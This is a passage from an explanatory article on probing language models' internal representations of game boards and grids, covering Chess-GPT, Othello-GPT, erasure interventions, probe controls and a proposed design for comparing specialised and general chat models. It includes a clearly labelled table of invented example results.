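where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and β is a constant fitted along with the probe. Fruits that the probe places close together therefore count as likely neighbours. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random pair of neighbours as more likely than a random pair that aren't, so guessing would score 0.5.

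In a middle layer of the smallest model, the probe scored 0.78 on a 4×4 grid without worked examples and 0.76 with 16 of them. The examples did not make the grid easier for the probe to read, so better answers must have come from something else.

A score of 0.78 indicates a rough map. A 4×4 grid has 24 pairs of neighbours and 96 other pairs, and at this score the probe would, on average, rank a pair of neighbours below about 21 of those 96. The linear probe in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* recovered the board far more accurately from a model trained only on chess, though the measures and tasks differ. Matsutani and colleagues' baseline replaces the activations with random noise, so it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that neighbouring words leave traces in each other's activations.

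The worked examples did change which directions in the model's activations represented the map. In the last layer, a probe fitted to prompts without examples scored only 0.66 on activations from prompts with 16 examples, while a probe fitted to the 16-example prompts scored 0.74. The two probes used mostly different directions. Likewise, a chess probe fitted to bare transcripts might miss the board when the transcript is part of a conversation, because the same model might represent it along other directions there.

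The examples also made the activations for fruits in the pairs reflect the grid more closely, and increased the share of the model's attention that went to the list of fruits when it chose its answer. This link between the question and the map seemed to be missing in Lepori and colleagues' experiment.

### Does the model use the map?

Matsutani and colleagues then tried to erase the grid. At every layer, they removed the directions their probe used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this 20 times. Removing anything from a network can harm its predictions, so they also removed random directions of the same number and size for comparison. If the model uses the grid, erasing it should harm predictions more than removing random directions does.

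The table shows how much each erasure lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on a 4×4 grid. A value of 0.1 means the probability fell by about a tenth.

| Model | No examples: grid erased | No examples: random directions erased | 16 examples: grid erased | 16 examples: random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
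| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Across the three models and five shapes, erasing the grid did more damage than erasing random directions in only 1 of 15 comparisons without worked examples, but in 9 of 15 with 16 examples. Adding the examples increased the damage from erasing the grid, relative to erasing random directions, in all 15 comparisons, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that worked examples make the model use its map more, though still only partially.

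Most of that shift comes from the comparison condition, random erasure. With examples, it did less damage in all 15 cases, while the damage from erasing the grid rose in eight and fell in seven. The examples may therefore have made the models' predictions more robust in general, while the map's contribution stayed about the same. The erasure was also incomplete, and the probe still scored 0.68 afterwards in the middle layer of the smallest model. Small effects therefore don't prove that the model ignores the map. Still, this is far weaker evidence of use than the pawn-erasing edit in Chess-GPT.

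The models could also use a shortcut that requires no map of the grid. On a 4×4 grid, the six completed pairs and the question contain 13 of the 16 fruits, and no fruit is the answer to two questions. A model that learns from the examples to choose an unused fruit has only three options, so it will be right a third of the time by guessing. As the number of examples grew, the models increasingly chose one of those three. When the researchers shuffled the list of fruits, which destroys most of the information about the grid, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before.

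Elimination can't explain everything, because the models chose correctly among the three remaining fruits more often than chance. The clearest improvement was in commercial models, which the researchers prevented from writing out long reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra was right more than 80% of the time with 32 examples. Shuffling the list clearly hurt all three commercial models tested, so they must have relied heavily on the order of the fruits. These results are the best evidence that a general model uses such a map, but nobody has looked for one inside these models, whose activations outsiders can't probe.

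### Othello from a few examples

Matsutani and colleagues also tested the use of worked examples on Othello. They gave Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models a list of 8 to 52 moves and asked for the next one, without mentioning Othello or its rules. Each worked example contained the moves of a different game and a legal next move. Over 300 test positions, the models chose legal moves more often when given more examples.

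The gain may have little to do with tracking which player owns each disc. A program that picks one of the 64 squares at random makes a legal move 16% of the time, but one that avoids squares already in the transcript does so 41% of the time. Worked examples could easily teach a model never to repeat a square. It could do better still by choosing empty squares next to occupied ones, because every legal move touches an opposing disc. Neither rule requires knowing who owns each disc, which Othello-GPT does track.

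The researchers didn't probe the models for a representation of the board in this test. The models may have tracked the discs poorly throughout, or they may have had a usable representation from the start but needed the examples to apply it, as the fruit experiments suggest sometimes happens.

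## How to compare the two kinds of model, and what a chat model's result would show

Researchers already have most of what they need for the missing comparison. Karvonen has published the code for Chess-GPT, several developers have released general models with tens of billions of parameters, and any chess program can supply the true board positions. Making the comparison fair is harder because the two kinds of model differ in size, vocabulary and training data. Each difference can shift a probe's score without changing how well the model encodes the board.

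### The same test for both models

A base model is the fairest match for Chess-GPT, because both learned only by predicting the next token. Researchers should also test the chat version of the same base model, since any difference between the two versions would show the effect of the later training.

Every model would receive the same bare PGN transcripts, some from human games and some from random legal games. The human games should be more recent than the general model's training data, which might otherwise contain them. Chess-GPT accepts at most 1,023 characters, or roughly 90 moves by each player, so random games that run longer have to stop early.

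The next step is to record activations at the end of each move. Chess-GPT has one token per character, while a general model's tokens may combine several, so researchers have to match the reading points by their place in the text. The obvious choice is the last token containing any part of the move. Researchers could also try the full stop that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used, because it gives the network more tokens to finish updating its representation of the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues recorded activations only just before White moves, so "mine" and "yours" always referred to the same colours.

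Researchers can't know in advance which layer encodes the board most clearly, so they must fit probes at every layer. They should choose the best layer on one set of games and report its accuracy on another. Otherwise, a general model with 80 layers would have five times as many chances of a lucky high score as Chess-GPT with 16.

The probes for both models also need the same labels. A general model may have learned to represent pieces as White's and Black's, as chess books do, rather than as "mine" and "yours". Separate probes for each player's turns, which Karvonen used, work in either case, because on White's turns "mine" and "white" are the same label.

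The main result should be whole-board accuracy at each move number, reported separately for human and random games. An average over all moves could hide a fall in accuracy from perfect in the opening to poor later in the game.

Each model should then choose a next move with written reasoning switched off, so that researchers can compare the board it encodes with that move. The models should also choose moves by the same method, because the method can affect how often they make illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model made an illegal move in 11% of games against a random opponent when it picked its most probable move, and in 25% when it sampled from its four most probable moves.

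### What a probe can achieve without a good board

The simplest control is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. Li and colleagues' two-layer probe misclassified 26.2% of squares on the untrained network, compared with 1.7% on the trained Othello-GPT. Each model needs its own untrained copy, of the same size and given the same tokens, because a larger random network may preserve more information about the moves.

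A second probe should receive simple facts about the moves instead of activations. Garg did this for Othello with three increasingly informative sets of facts. Using only the move number and the square's position, the probe classified 62% of squares correctly. Adding the squares used in the last four moves raised this to 66%. A full record of who had placed a disc on each square and when raised it to 80%, even though the record ignored later changes in the discs' colour.

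Garg calls such a score the floor, and measures how much of the remaining distance the model's activations cover:

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is 100% in Othello and chess because the moves fully determine the board. A linear probe on Othello-GPT scored 74% with black/white labels, which is below the floor and gives a negative U. With mine/yours labels, the probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%, covering 92% of the distance from floor to ceiling. Only the second score is evidence that the network computes which discs have changed colour.

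For chess, a comparable floor could use a board on which pieces appear on their destination squares but never leave their old ones. A probe that beats this floor must be using some information about departures and captures. The result still depends on which facts the researchers let the floor use, so they should choose several floors before they look at the models' scores, and publish them all.

Probe results from general models also need to be compared with a baseline. Linear probes on two sizes of Llama-2 predict the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. Garg found that short letter sequences in the places' names were enough to reach 0.61. The probes still close at least 70% of the gap between 0.61 and 1, but for places in New York City they do no better than spelling alone.

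### Shuffled labels and equal probes

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this on ELMo, an older language model, using probes that identified each word's part of speech. Each word in the vocabulary was also given a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels have no connection to grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The paper defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

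| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The two-layer probe is slightly more accurate on real labels, but it memorises so well that its accuracy reveals little about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has found the property in question or something irrelevant.

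This method needs adapting for chess. Most positions after the opening occur only once, so a probe that memorised a random label for each position would still fail on new games, and the control would be useless. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs, such as the latest move. For example, the label for h7 might be "my bishop" after every `Nf3`, whatever is actually on that square.

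A probe might also exploit the move number, since a board after move 5 looks very different from one after move 50. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control for a similar problem in written reasoning, where a probe could do well just by recognising how far along the text it was. The control shuffles the real labels among examples from the same place in the text. In chess, this would mean swapping boards between different games at the same move number, such as move 20. A probe fitted to the swapped boards can learn what a typical board looks like at that stage but nothing about the particular game, so its score is a baseline for the real probe.

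Selectivity also has problems as a way to rank models. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels make the task artificially simple. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same random label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method appeared the least selective when tested with random labels, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random-label scores are therefore best used to check for memorisation, and whole-board accuracy to compare how well the models encode the board.

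Probe size is a particular concern here because a linear probe has more weights when it reads more activations. A probe on Chess-GPT's 512 activations has 6,656 weights per square, while one on a general model with 4,096 activations would have 53,248. The extra weights could help the larger probe detect the board, or an accidental pattern that resembles it.

One remedy is to fit the probe to all 64 squares together and limit it to 512 directions in the activations. Chess-GPT's activations have only 512 dimensions, so this limit restricts only the general model's probe. Its fitting can still select the best 512 directions from a larger space, so researchers should also try tighter limits on both probes. Keeping only the directions in which activations vary most would be a mistake for the general model, because its largest variations may have nothing to do with chess.

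Researchers should also vary the number of games used to fit the probes. If a model represents the board clearly, a probe should need few examples to read it. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million Othello games available, but their probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures clarity by the length of the shortest message that would convey the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, with a shorter message indicating a clearer representation.

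### Whether each model uses its board

To test whether the models use the board, researchers could repeat Karvonen's piece-erasing intervention on each one. He tested 5,000 positions and sampled five moves from each. The same scale won't suit both models, because a general model may make more illegal moves even without any edit. A fairer measure is

effect = (E − B) / (N − B)

where B is the share of moves that are legal on the altered board before the edit, E is the share after it, and N is the share of legal moves in ordinary play. For the larger Chess-GPT this gives (92.0 − 40.5) / (99.9 − 40.5), or 87%. The smaller one scores 84%.

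Researchers should also compare each edit with random edits of the same size, as Matsutani and colleagues did. They should choose the edit's strength and layers separately for each model, using positions that don't appear in the final test. A strength that works on Chess-GPT might be negligible or destructive in a network with larger activations.

Comparing how the board probe and the move prediction depend on the activations is quicker than editing the activations, but less informative. Balogh and Jelasity calculated which change to the last layer's activations would most improve each one, and found that the two changes were almost at right angles in every model. They take this as evidence that the probe and the prediction rely on separate information. As with their other probe results, the last layer may be too late in the model to look for this, so editing earlier layers is a better test.

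### Complications with chat models

The general model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can affect the result. A tokeniser may split the names of squares inconsistently, which is why Bhaskar and colleagues added new tokens for them. If `Nf3` is one token in some places and two or three in others, the model has to learn that they mean the same thing. To measure this effect, researchers could train a new copy of Chess-GPT with the general model's tokeniser. If the copy tracks the board less accurately than the original, the tokeniser explains at least part of the gap between the general model and Chess-GPT.

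Experiments by Lepori and colleagues, in which models represented a grid without using it, suggest that the transcript's position in a conversation also matters. Researchers should compare a bare transcript, a transcript with PGN headers, one in the user's message and one at the start of the model's reply. They should fit new probes for each format and test them on the other formats, because the model may represent the board along different directions in each.

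Instruction training can change how a chat model plays even if the model's internal representation of the board stays intact. The model might comment on the game, choose a simple move for a beginner or decline to answer without a diagram. Comparing its activations and moves with those of its base version can show whether it plays differently because of these habits or because it tracks the board less well.

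The most serious complication is written reasoning, because a model can use the text it writes to keep track of the board. Some models write a long answer even on a "non-reasoning" setting, so researchers should record the activations at the end of the transcript and require the model to give its move immediately afterwards.

A test of internal tracking would give the model only the earlier moves and forbid it to write anything except its next move. Two prompts in *ChessArena* each meet only one of these requirements. The "Blindfold" prompt provides only the earlier moves, but it tells the model to reconstruct the game and lets it reason at any length. The "Bullet" prompt forbids every word except the move, but it supplies the position in FEN.

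Chat products may also have tools that can run a chess program or search the web, so researchers would have to turn these off. With a commercial service, they may be unable to confirm that the model used no tools or hidden reasoning. They also won't know how much chess the training data contained, or whether it included exercises in converting PGN to FEN.

Most commercial models have closed weights, so outside researchers can't probe their activations or intervene on them. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, well above Chess-GPT's, although the rating scales differ. Some general models now play much better than the small specialised ones, but these ratings don't show whether their activations encode the board more accurately.

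### An experiment on dilution

Even a perfectly fair comparison of existing models could not explain why one model was better. To separate the effect of too few games from the effect of dilution, researchers would have to train models from scratch on known amounts of chess data.

Exposure equals the mixing ratio multiplied by the total number of training tokens, so it is impossible to change one of the three on its own. A practical design would therefore have two series that share one condition:

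| Series | Chess tokens | Mixing ratio | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure fixed | 1 billion | 100%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% | 1 billion to 1 trillion |
| Mixing ratio fixed | 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion | 1% | 10 billion to 300 billion |

The largest exposure requires about 11 million games, at the earlier estimate of 280 tokens per game. Karvonen used more than that, so researchers would not have to repeat any game. They should spread the games evenly through training, because games near the end might have more influence than games near the beginning.

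The other text must contain no chess. If 0.01% of it were about chess, a trillion-token run would include another 100 million chess tokens, 10% more than intended. Later runs could add chess lessons and annotated games to measure whether related text helps.

Researchers would repeat both series at several model sizes, such as 25 million, 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Seven conditions at each size, with three runs of each, would require 84 models. The compute needed for a run is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the largest run would need 64,000 times as much as the smallest. A smaller project could leave out the runs that need the most compute and estimate the trend from the others, but it would have no direct evidence at the low ratios typical of general models.

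If accuracy stays steady throughout the fixed-exposure series, that would mean that the number of games matters rather than their share of the training data. If accuracy drops sharply in smaller models but not in larger ones, that would suggest that chess and other text compete for the model's capacity. A drop at the same ratio of chess to other text in models of every size would suggest that the cause is the training process, for example because updates from other text keep undoing what the model learns from chess.

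The total amount of training also varies within each series, which complicates these conclusions. Extra web text could improve abilities that help with chess, or give the model more time to learn. Researchers should compare all seven conditions together to check whether exposure and mixing ratio each predict accuracy after controlling for the other.

Seeing too few games can produce a poor result even without dilution. Balogh and Jelasity's chess-only models, trained on 500,000 games, made legal moves only about 95% to 97% of the time. A general model trained on as few games might track the board badly for that reason alone.

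### An invented example

All the numbers below are invented. They compare a specialised model that has 512 activations per token with a general base model that has 4,096, on 1,000 human games and 1,000 random ones. "Move 20" means each player has made 20 moves.

| Invented result | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Squares right at move 20, human games | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| Same squares, from simple facts about the moves | 85% | 85% |
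| Whole boards right at move 10, human games | 98% | 85% |
| Whole boards right at move 20, human games | 90% | 45% |
| Whole boards right at move 40, human games | 78% | 10% |
| Whole boards right at move 20, random games | 72% | 8% |
| Legal moves in ordinary play | 99.8% | 97% |
| Legal on the altered board, no edit | 40% | 38% |
| Legal on the altered board, random edit | 42% | 46% |
| Legal on the altered board, piece erased | 92% | 55% |

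The per-square scores differ by only 2.6 percentage points, but the specialised model's probe covers 97% of the distance from the 85% floor to a perfect score, compared with 80% for the general model. The specialised model also has twice as many perfect boards at move 20. With 1,000 games, the margin of error on the general model's 45% is about three points, so chance can't explain that difference.

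The general model clearly encodes something about the position, since its probe scores far above the floor. But its result on random games suggests that it relies heavily on familiar patterns. It makes a legal move 97% of the time in ordinary play, so a test of legal moves alone would have made the two models look similar.

Erasing the piece in the intervention raises the general model's share of legal moves by 17 points, but a random edit raises it by 8, so only the remaining 9 points are evidence that the model uses the board state the probe decodes. The corresponding figure for the specialised model is 50 points.

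Suppose the chat version of the general model encodes 43% of boards correctly at move 20, almost the same as the base version. Suppose also that it makes a legal move 96% of the time when it continues a bare transcript, but only 60% of the time when a user asks for a move. Chat training would then have left the model's encoding of the board largely intact, and the problem would be in using that encoding to answer a question.

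### What each outcome would mean

A real comparison could produce any of four broad results for a general or chat model.

| Result | What it would support | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Board decodable and used | The model represents the position, and its moves depend on that representation | That the board is as accurate as a specialised model's, or that the model uses it in every format |
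| Board decodable but apparently unused | Training on mixed text can produce activations that contain the board | That the model never uses the board, since the edit may have missed the right layer or directions |
| Board not decodable, yet good play | The model can choose good moves by some route that the probe doesn't detect | That it has no internal board, or that it plans ahead |
| Neither a decodable board nor good play | This model doesn't track the game well under these conditions | That general models can't do so, or that dilution is the cause |

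The third row is the easiest to misread. Li and colleagues' linear probes missed the board in Othello-GPT because of how the squares were labelled. A probe could miss the board in a general model in the same way if the model stores pieces by type, by the squares they attack or in some other form that doesn't match a list of 64 squares. The model might also play well by recalling typical moves, without keeping track of the full board.

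Good moves are also weak evidence about how a model chose them. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) reviewed 84 groups of chess studies and classified what each had tested. They distinguished between the abilities to represent a position, search through continuations and choose a move, and did not accept strong moves alone as evidence that a system looks ahead.

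A chat model's failure would limit how far researchers can generalise from small game models to chat models, but it would not refute the results from the specialised models. Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT show that a network can develop an internal board by learning to predict moves, and this remains true even if a different network, trained mostly on other text, does not. Challenging those results would require finding a fault in the original experiments, such as a floor as high as the probe's score. Garg's floor does undermine the linear black/white score for Othello-GPT, but the mine/yours result is well above it.

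A chat model's success would not show that it encodes the game equally well either. Both models could pass a test of legal moves or get 97% of squares right and still differ greatly in long or unusual games. Before claiming that the models are equal, researchers should decide how small a difference counts as equal, such as two percentage points in whole-board accuracy at every move number on random games. If both models get about 90% of boards right, each must be tested on roughly 7,000 games to reduce the margin of error on the difference to one point. The intervention would also have to work about equally well on both, because a model that encodes the board accurately but rarely uses it would not be able to follow the game as well.
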